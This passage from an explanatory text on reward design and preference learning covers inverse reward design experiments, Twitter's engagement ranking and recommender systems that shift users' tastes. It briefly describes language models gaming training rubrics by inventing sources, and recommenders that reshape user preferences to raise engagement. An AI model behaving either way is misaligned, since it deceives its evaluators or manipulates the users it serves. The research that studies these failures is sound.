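Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of weights from the posterior, find each route's lowest score under any of them, and choose the route whose lowest score is highest. This robot takes the detour, which avoids a regret of 6 if the penalty for lava is in fact 10.

Such a robot's caution depends on how many weights it draws from the posterior. If a dangerous possibility has a 2% posterior probability, a sample of ten will miss it 82% of the time and a sample of a hundred will miss it 13% of the time. Taking the worst case separately for each square was substantially more robust in the paper's tests than taking it over the whole route. Suppose one sample in ten makes lava bad and one in ten, independently, makes ice bad. Only one in a hundred makes both bad, but a planner that uses the worst sample for each square needs only one of each kind to treat both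 as bad.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot has drawn two reward functions. Route 1 scores 10 under the first and 3 under the second, while route 2 scores 2 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 2, so the robot takes route 1. If scores are instead measured relative to route 2, by subtracting 2 under the first function and 4 under the second, route 1 scores 8 and −1 and route 2 scores 0 under both. The worst cases are now −1 and 0, so the robot takes route 2. The subtraction changes the decision but not the gap between the routes under either function, and only those gaps are meaningful. The posterior doesn't determine where zero should be, because shifting the training features in this way leaves it unchanged.

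"Inverse Reward Design" compares three reference points. Giving the starting position a fixed value of zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average features from training makes it fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training. The third compares each route with all other available routes. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that a familiar kind of route usually existed. The paper expects the right choice to depend on the situation.

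Minimising the worst regret would avoid the problem, since subtracting the same number from both routes' rewards doesn't change the regret. But in the table above, this rule would send the robot over the lava. The direct route's maximum regret is 6, if lava has a reward of −10, while the detour's is 14, if lava has a reward of +10.

Worst-case regret may be more useful for choosing what an agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training in which an adversary picks the game levels where the agent's regret is highest. These tend to be levels where the intended goal and a convenient substitute call for different behavior. In the game Cheese in the Corner, every method of this type led agents to pursue the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from the substitute. Training on randomly drawn levels failed at shares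 where these methods succeeded. However, the adversary needs some distinguishing levels to pick from, and the Lavaland designer's maps had no lava.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs in which a robot using IRD entered lava with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

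In the two easier versions, the robot had features that identified each kind of terrain. The first version was the case described above, in which the proxy contained no useful information about lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava produced the same reading as the target on the first sensor and the same reading as grass on the second. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the first sensor might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. Under IRD, a reward that relied on the second sensor would have explained the proxy equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. IRD reliably reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both versions.

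The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot observed each square as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer took 1,000 readings from these three terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the reward directly from the numbers. The formula gave lava an arbitrary value, but many other formulas would have produced the same behaviour in training, including some that gave lava a low value. The IRD robot avoided lava in this version nearly as well as in the easier ones.

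In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. IRD did worse because the robot had to find a linear formula that reproduced behaviour planned on the labels, while also working out how uncertain that formula was. This failure may matter more than the successes, since robots commonly use learned classifiers to recognise their surroundings.

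In all of these tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either picked the proxy reward function at random or set it themselves, rather than having study participants write one. Their model of the designer also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. If designers tend to forget the same kinds of penalty, a designer's proxy could mislead the robot even about familiar terrain such as grass.

### Avoiding gold as well as lava

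A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. More recent experiments give an idea of how much reward this caution loses. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) inferred a posterior over rewards from demonstrations in 100 random grids, then compared planning for the average with planning for the worst tenth of the posterior. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100.

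| Inference method | True score, average planning | True score, cautious planning | Worst tenth, average planning | Worst tenth, cautious planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (slow, accurate) | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL (their method) | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL (fast, overconfident) | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference when the inference was good, but it helped a lot with AVRIL, whose 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. These grids had nothing as bad as lava, so they probably understate the benefit of caution. They do show the problem with gold, though, because a robot planning for the worst would have rejected the truly best policy. That policy scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases because it went through squares the demonstrator had never visited.

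IRD also assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, or close to it. If the features are the amounts of red, green and blue in the terrain, a penalty on the red of lava also penalises the red in brown earth, and there may be no set of weights that expresses what the designer wants. Unless the prior gives some probability to a reward near the true one, the inference will settle on a wrong reward with high confidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports this failure. When the true reward contained interactions between features and the system assumed a linear one, it assigned nearly all the probability to its answer but still had high regret in new environments.

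IRD's remaining limitation is that it is slow, because it has to solve many planning problems. Bajgar and colleagues avoid most of this work by inferring the Q-values first and then computing the reward from them in a single step. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 at the video game Pong, while a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty scored 20.0. Their method learns from demonstrations, and IRD's second approximation turns a proxy into demonstrations, so the same technique might work for reward design.

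### Getting more evidence from the designer

A finished proxy shows only which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues describe a traveller writing a reward function for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 daytime flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later books one because it is cheap.

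In their method, active IRD, she chooses from a small set of reward functions, none of which needs to be right. Under one, the best option might be the $6 overnight flight, and under another, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Picking the best of four reward functions can give only four answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 24 orderings. The method selects the question whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward. With simulated users, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers.

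A designer can also write a separate proxy for each environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(w | proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w) × P(proxy 2 | w) × …

Thirty people tuned rewards for grid maps, and 60 tuned them for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than finding one reward function for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. It helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

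In a follow-up study, participants quickly wrote rewards for maps on which many functions would have worked, but those rewards led to higher regret on other maps. Such maps rule out few alternatives. Participants could also see the desired route, whereas a real designer has to decide what it should be. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so it would still have crossed the lava in the earlier example.

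Neither method can learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, and Mindermann and colleagues name lava as an example. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot looks for informative environments and shows them to the designer before deployment. In a test, 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Cars whose designers had seen the scenes chosen by the robot committed fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than cars whose designers had seen random or crowded scenes. Some useful scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward led to a crash. Someone still has to put lava into the simulator, as with the stairs in the plate-carrying case.

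In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot ask some of its questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches, asks people which of several reward functions works best in each environment, and updates its posterior before the next batch. The answers let it learn that gold is good. Until it has them, it plans cautiously, which is meant to keep it out of the lava. In simulated grids, the robot adapted quickly to new features. The system relies on people to keep answering. A later case covers when a robot should ask at all.

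Extra evidence can also conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a user who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Suppose her words imply an 89.9% chance that she prefers toast, 10% that she prefers soup and 0.1% that she prefers cake, and her past meals imply the same with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying the two, following Bayes' rule for independent evidence, gives soup a probability of 85%, although each source gave it only 10%.

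At least one source must rest on a wrong model of the user, so they suggest falling back on a broader range of possible reward functions. A flight assistant would then consider the cheapest flight, the fastest and the compromises in between, and check with the user. As the range widens, the assistant can do less without asking. They tested their method only in a toy environment.

Similar problems arise when developers train language models on rubrics, which are written criteria for scoring answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that satisfy a rubric's wording but miss its intended meaning. It treats the rubric as a single guess at the intended criteria, much as IRD treats a proxy, and suggests training on several plausible versions. This would help only if the versions differed on the criterion a model could exploit. If they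 all reward an answer for citing sources and none requires the sources to exist, a model can score well on every version by inventing sources.

### Objects the robot has never seen

An IRD robot has no information about lava beyond what the designer's reward implies. A person would know that lava is dangerous, and language models encode a lot of this kind of knowledge. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses this knowledge to help robots deal with new objects.

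Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot uses IRL to learn a reward function from the demonstrations. The language model GPT-4o then compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scene and describes what the person seems to want, such as to pack art supplies. When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it a "distractor". It matches modelling clay to the paintbrush, for example, but labels a toothbrush a distractor. The robot then plans with its old reward function as if the clay were a paintbrush, without retraining.

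Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The robot had to keep drinks away from things that water would damage, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a bag, and put things in a drawer. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it what the person wanted. For each method, they measured how often the reward was higher for the movement the person would prefer out of two. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the bag and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. On a real robot arm, GIFT also correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

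GIFT can therefore recognise some of the gold that a worst-case planner would avoid, but it lacks that planner's caution because it doesn't measure its confidence in a match and can't decline to make one. Amin and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is small if matched objects are similar and similar objects have similar rewards. But the language model judges the similarity, so if it wrongly judges two objects to be similar, the assumption fails without warning. The tests also gave the model clean descriptions of every object, which a robot's camera might not supply.

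The "distractor" label could be especially risky for objects that are dangerous in a new way. Suppose a person demonstrates keeping a mug of coffee away from a laptop, and the language model infers that they want to keep liquids away from electronics. If someone later puts a lit candle on the table, the model may label it a distractor because it has nothing to do with that aim. The robot would then have no reason to avoid carrying a paper cup through the flame.

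## Twitter's ranking algorithm: engagement read as preference

The Lavaland robot had a single reward function from its designer to interpret, while a social media company has billions of recorded choices to learn from. But people make many of those choices within seconds, while scrolling. The company's ranking algorithm uses them to decide what to show next, on the assumption that people want more of whatever they react to.

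Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how this worked at Twitter, now called X. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and staying on the post for at least two minutes. An algorithm of this kind multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

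score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(retweet) + w₃ × P(long stay) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reply and a long stay are worth 10 points each and a retweet is worth 1. A user has a 2% chance of replying to a friend's wedding photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 3% chance of staying on it for a long time, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.51. For a stranger's insult aimed at a politician she supports, the chances are 6%, 3% and 4%, so the insult scores 0.6 + 0.03 + 0.4 = 1.03 and appears above the photo in her feed. She might reply only to tell the stranger off, but every reply counts the same.

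The score is a learned utility function. It relies on revealed preference, the inference that if a user engages with a post, she wanted to see it. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system*, a public description of how the company ranks search results, makes the same inference. It says people will be shown the content they will find "most relevant and valuable", which the models identify by predicting what people will engage with.

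### From quick reactions to new posts

The algorithm learns from posts the user has already seen and then scores new ones, including some from accounts she doesn't follow. Her reactions to friends' posts may not reliably predict her reactions to strangers' posts. Facebook does this too, suggesting posts from pages and groups she hasn't followed or joined, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

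The company also treats a user's quick reactions as showing what she would choose if she planned her feed carefully. An algorithm could correctly predict every reply she makes and still be wrong about which posts she was glad to have seen.

Clicks are an imperfect record even of people's quick reactions to an article, because they also depend on how the article is presented. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that randomised the position of news articles and the number of likes or shares displayed beside them. Both affected what people clicked, and the displayed counts predicted clicks better than position or the article's political stance did. A model that attributes those clicks to the article itself will overrate articles that are already popular.

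The log also depends on the algorithm's past decisions. As *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out, an earlier estimate of a post's appeal determines who sees it and how high in the list, so a model fitted to the log may partly learn what the recommender showed. Random assignment helps with this. For example, the website Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks could come only from the wording. But such tests measure what makes people click, and people may click on a headline they later wish they had ignored.

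### The Twitter audit

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them and hid those posts until the survey. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both feeds.

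Participants then answered questions about every post, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about each side. Finally, for every post, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. Some people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 pairs of feeds.

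The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects users' deliberate choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both feeds, so that choice doesn't explain any extra anger in the ranked feed. The table shows the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

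| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

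Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms choose algorithms partly by whether users come back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions. Among political posts, anger increased far more than any other emotion, and the anger that posters expressed rose by 0.75 SD.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engagement reveals preference. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their behaviour implied that they preferred it. When asked, people preferred it only slightly overall, and they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

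The ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological feed, which was a strong comparison because participants had picked the accounts in it themselves. Engagement therefore seems to carry some information about what people want. But the same score also favoured political posts that readers would rather not have seen, and Twitter could not have detected this from engagement alone.

The survey answers could also mislead. Someone may enjoy a vicious post about a politician but be embarrassed to admit it, or may answer carelessly after 20 sets of questions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. They also had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts' emotion and partisanship, with similar results, but those ratings could not show whether people had reported their own preferences accurately.

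The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Because the ranked feed influences whom people follow, the comparison with followed accounts doesn't fully isolate the feed's effect.

The audit measured reactions to individual posts, which may not last. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' general feelings about their political opponents between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The two results are consistent if a hostile post makes people feel worse about their opponents only briefly. Neither study could measure what happens when an algorithm promotes angry posts and people learn to write more of them. A feed might also change what its users want, which the next case covers.

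### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People might spend more time on a feed they hardly prefer because companies earn money from attention and design their feeds to hold it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this could also happen on a platform whose only goal was its users' happiness.

They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host concludes that she loves them and brings more. She may have hoped he would move the bowl. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

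Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides the user into two selves. While she is still interested, her reflective self gets an average value v from each post and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, she remains interested with probability q. Her impulsive self reacts to posts without weighing these values. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, a post draws her on to the next one before her reflective self can decide to leave. Once she has lost interest, she gets nothing from further posts but still gives up W on each.

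If she visits, the expected number of posts she reads, and the expected utility of the visit to her reflective self, are

posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line, the first term covers the posts she reads while she is interested and the second covers those she reads afterwards.

The table uses v = 2 and W = 1. Its first row is the starting point. The posts are more moreish in the next two rows, and her interest lasts longer in the last two.

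| Interest lasts (q) | Moreishness (p) | Posts read | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the average visit doubles from two posts to four, the user may be getting twice as much from the platform or nothing at all, and the company can't tell which from the length of the visit. It could run a perfect randomised test, correctly find that a new algorithm lengthens visits, and adopt it even though it makes every visit worthless.

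When p is above 2/3 and q is still 1/2, a visit has negative utility, so the reflective self, who decides whether to open the app, stops coming. If a company kept making its posts more moreish, visits would grow longer until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Moreish posts can also be good ones. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, while q stays at 1/2. Utility then rises from 2 to a peak of 3 at p = 1/2, when she reads three posts. Beyond that, utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.84, while the number of posts she reads keeps rising, to about 7.4. Engagement would be a good guide to utility up to p = 1/2, but a company that maximised engagement would keep raising p after utility had started to fall.

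The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is normative, like the earlier one that Alice's delays were a mistake. Not everyone accepts that the purpose of recommender systems is to satisfy preferences. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

The model may be too optimistic in assuming that the user correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth and stays away if that value is negative, so that a visit never has negative expected utility. Someone who opens the app to read two posts, forgetting that she usually reads ten, could keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off.

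Her decision to come back is still useful evidence, since she often makes it more deliberately than the decision to read the next post. Milli and colleagues mention a method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits to judge whether recommendations served people's considered preferences. In the simplest version of the two-selves model, this method would give no warning, because she returns every time until utility reaches zero. If the value of her other activities varied from day to day, she would come less often as the feed got worse, and the company could notice before she quit. But people also return out of habit, so return visits can't fully replace asking them.

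### Ranking by what users say they want

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the roughly 20 posts that person had rated. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to see others like it. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the feed, with ties broken at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The reduction in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

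So ranking by stated preferences might give people a more pleasant feed that agrees with them more. They may want exactly that on reflection, in which case a utility function that represents only their own preferences would be correct. But no measure of individual preference can show whether such a feed is good for society.

Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own groups, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side, unlike some other group biases, may be partly deliberate.

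They also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more posts from their own side. The tie-break changes the order of two posts only when a reader is equally willing to see both, so readers lose little by their own account. All these results come from a small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. With millions of posts to choose from, a feed might be able to include civil posts from political opponents that readers would welcome.

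A real platform can't survey people about every post, so it would have to predict their answers from a small sample. The model making those predictions could fail on new posts, just as an engagement model can. Meta has started to make such predictions. In January 2026, it announced that it had added a "User True Interest Survey" to Facebook's video recommendations, to go beyond likes and watch time.

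The wording of the question matters as well. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 people had listed as interests with those they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they read most was on their list, but randomly reassigning the lists between users would still have given 62%. On average, only 23% of the categories that were either on a person's list or among those they read most were in both groups.

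People may be bad at describing their interests in general terms. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a similar gap in conversations with chatbots, where people's written feedback was more informative about their ratings than their answers to a survey of priorities. The Twitter audit avoided much of this difficulty by asking about particular posts, but people's answers may still depend on the setting they have in mind. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found that people who curated a feed for a fictional user considered that user's relationships and what would be appropriate in a shared space, not just what someone would enjoy reading.

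### Telling the algorithm what to show

Some wishes are nearly impossible to infer from behaviour. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) mentions a person who wants fewer posts about a television series because they haven't caught up with it. Their clicks would suggest that they love the series and want more posts about it.

Since 13 October 2026, Facebook users have been able to describe their interests in their own words. Instagram has a similar control called Your Algorithm. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the Meta system behind it. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "reality TV" or "painting". A separate step checks that enough of the person's activity supports each one. The person can then delete interests or add new ones, and the recommender uses the edited list to find and rank posts.

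When 393 people reviewed 7,261 of these inferred interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Their reasons for rejecting the rest show how revealed preference can fail. In 41% of rejections, the person had viewed the content but wasn't interested in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. More viewing data might have increased the system's confidence in the first kind of mistake, which a user could correct with a single deletion.

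The edits affect which videos people receive. On the day people added interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. In a randomised test, switching off all the parts of the system that respond to additions lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The ordinary recommender would have delivered the remaining matches anyway.

What people did with the videos is harder to interpret:

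| | Videos matching a declared interest | Other recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more often | – |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | – |

Videos on declared interests did better on likes and feedback but worse on viewing time, so an algorithm that maximised viewing time would tend to show fewer of them. The two-selves model could explain this if people asked for videos they valued and then found others harder to stop watching. But Guo and colleagues did not assign the videos at random, so another explanation is possible. The system reserves some top positions for newly added interests, so it may show weaker videos on those subjects than it would otherwise have picked.

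### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. The person can now ask it to stop, but after asking, they might still watch the next video about the illness to the end.

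If a system treats the request as one more piece of evidence, enough finished videos will outweigh it. Suppose that after the request, the system puts the odds at 20 to 1 that the person doesn't want these videos, and that it treats someone who wants them as 1.5 times as likely to finish one as someone who doesn't. Seven finished videos multiply the odds that the person wants them by about 17, and eight multiply them by about 26, so after the eighth the estimate favors the person wanting the videos.

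The arithmetic is correct, but the choice model behind it is doubtful. The person may have made the request because they find such videos hard to stop watching. If so, they would finish the videos just as often whether or not they wanted them in the feed, and the right factor is 1, not 1.5. The request would then remain in force however many videos they finished.

Meta's two descriptions of its controls differ somewhat. Guo and colleagues store people's edits separately from inferred interests and give each edit priority until the person changes it. On Facebook, according to Trattner, Meta combines written instructions with existing signals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, adds that a new interest on Facebook gets extra weight only for a limited period.

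Giving a subject priority on the list doesn't guarantee that it will get priority in the feed, either. People's reactions to the videos they receive still train the ordinary recommender, which can bring back a deleted subject under a slightly different description. In a randomised test, lowering the rank of similar content cut the same-day reappearance of deleted interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, which had been letting some of that content through.

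Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. People should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to find out what will replace it. For a softer request, such as "show less", the system could still adapt to the user's behaviour. This seems better than adding every signal together, because it lets the user decide how much weight an instruction carries.

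An instruction treated as a fixed rule can go out of date, just as a click can. If a user bans disaster videos and a flood later threatens her town, she may need to see some of them. Searching for flood warnings or following the local emergency service would be better evidence that she had changed her mind than finishing a video the feed had shown her. Trattner would let searches and followed accounts keep working during a pause, so she could get the warnings without the system guessing whether her wishes had changed.

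European law covers part of this. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Voluntary guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with lasting effects. Trattner proposes testing the controls over time, such as by checking whether an excluded subject returns before the agreed date. Such a test would not cover users who never open the settings, and Trattner warns that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for them.

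## Recommenders that change what their users want

Twitter's algorithm could infer a user's preferences incorrectly because her replies were a poor guide to what she wanted to see. Even if it inferred them perfectly, its feed could harm her, because people acquire tastes from what they watch and hear. The learned utility could match her true utility every day while the feed gradually turned her into someone she would not have wanted to become.

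Suppose a feed shows a user ten videos a day. Her tastes are broad and hard to predict, so she watches five of them to the end. If she cared only about one football club, she would watch eight, because new clips of the club appear every hour and she would rarely skip one. Changing her tastes this way takes five days of showing her mostly football, during which she watches only three videos a day. A system that maximises the number she watches in a week will leave her tastes alone, because she would watch 5 × 3 + 2 × 8 = 31 videos if it changed them and 35 if it didn't. Over thirty days, she would watch 5 × 3 + 25 × 8 = 215 videos instead of 150, so a system that maximises the monthly number will change her tastes.

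A recommender can change its users' tastes without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest total reward, and a policy can affect what the user likes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give reasons why some tastes bring more engagement than others, for example that there may be more content to satisfy them or that they may be stronger. A system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

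Companies train recommenders to increase long-term engagement, often for good reasons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that maximising immediate engagement can reduce a service's long-term value to users. Its method predicts who will stay engaged from early signals, including "rabbit hole" browsing from one item to the next. In live tests, it raised both engagement and retention. But a company can't tell from retention alone whether people stayed because the feed matched their existing preferences or because their preferences had shifted to fit the feed.

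### Changing users without aiming to

A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can also change what its users want. If someone watches two football clips, it shows her more football. She learns the players' names and starts to care who wins, which makes her even more likely to click on football next time. Her tastes move towards whatever the system happened to show her early on, even though it isn't optimizing to change them.

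*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) provides some evidence from a randomised experiment on Spotify users. More personalised recommendations increased engagement, narrowed the range of content each person consumed, and made users less similar to each other. The recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own.

That last finding is the most relevant, because a lasting change in what people watch doesn't prove that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects just because the recommender learns from people's responses to it. If the system underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows her that subject and so has little chance to correct the mistake. A brief campaign could then reveal an interest she had all along. People's searches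 are better evidence that they have changed, although they may also search for something because they just learned it exists.

Users may deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model such users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* and find that, under some conditions, they are better off with a recommender that adapts to their resistance, even though they consume less. Resistance also makes their choices harder to interpret. If someone skips a video because she is afraid of liking it too much, a logit model will assign it a low utility, as if she found it dull.

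### Testing a recommender on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that before deploying a recommender, designers predict how it would change its users. This is hard because nobody can observe preferences directly, and the new recommender hasn't yet produced any data.

A list of numbers, u_t, represents a user's preferences at time t, and another list, x, represents each item. The item's value to the user is the weighted sum u_t·x. The model assumes that people choose from a feed by a version of the logit, so the probability of choosing an item rises with exp(β × u_t·x). It doesn't assume that how preferences change from one moment to the next is known.

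A neural network takes the feeds a user has seen and the choices she made, and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The logit model turns that distribution into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded choices well.

To test a new recommender, the designers let it produce a feed for a user with a known history. They draw a choice from the network's prediction, add the feed and the choice to her history, and repeat for many steps. By doing this for many users, they can see how the recommender would change people's preferences. The simulated histories may differ from any in the training data, which is itself a distributional shift. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different past recommenders would make the network reliable enough despite this shift.

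The designers then have to decide which changes are bad. The paper doesn't try to define this. It names some "safe shifts", meaning changes that seem unlikely to be harmful, and measures how far the recommender departs from them:

distance = Σ E[x_t·u_t(recommender) − x_t·u_t(safe)],

where x_t is the item the user picks under the new recommender. The distance is large if people value their choices highly only because the recommender has changed them.

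One candidate for a safe shift is no change, so u_t(safe) always equals the user's initial preferences. This is crude, because people's tastes also change without any recommender. The second candidate would ideally be the preferences a user would develop if she could see all the content and choose freely. Since nobody can collect such data, Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences she would develop if her feed were random.

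They tested this on simulated users, because checking the method required knowing people's true preferences. The users' tastes tended to drift towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the space of possible tastes, users chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender optimising for the long run would gain by shifting users' tastes.

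The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalised recommender also optimised for the long run, but its training objective gave equal weight to all three sets.

| Judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
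| Her preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-run recommender produced the most engagement, but users chose items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. By the sum of the three scores, it did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalised one.

The researchers trained the penalised recommender on the same sum they used to judge it, so the 40% result shows that a system can optimise this measure, not that the measure captures what is good for people. The penalised recommender's engagement was about 30% lower than the ordinary long-run recommender's, a loss that a company might not accept. The random feed also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the two ordinary recommenders, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

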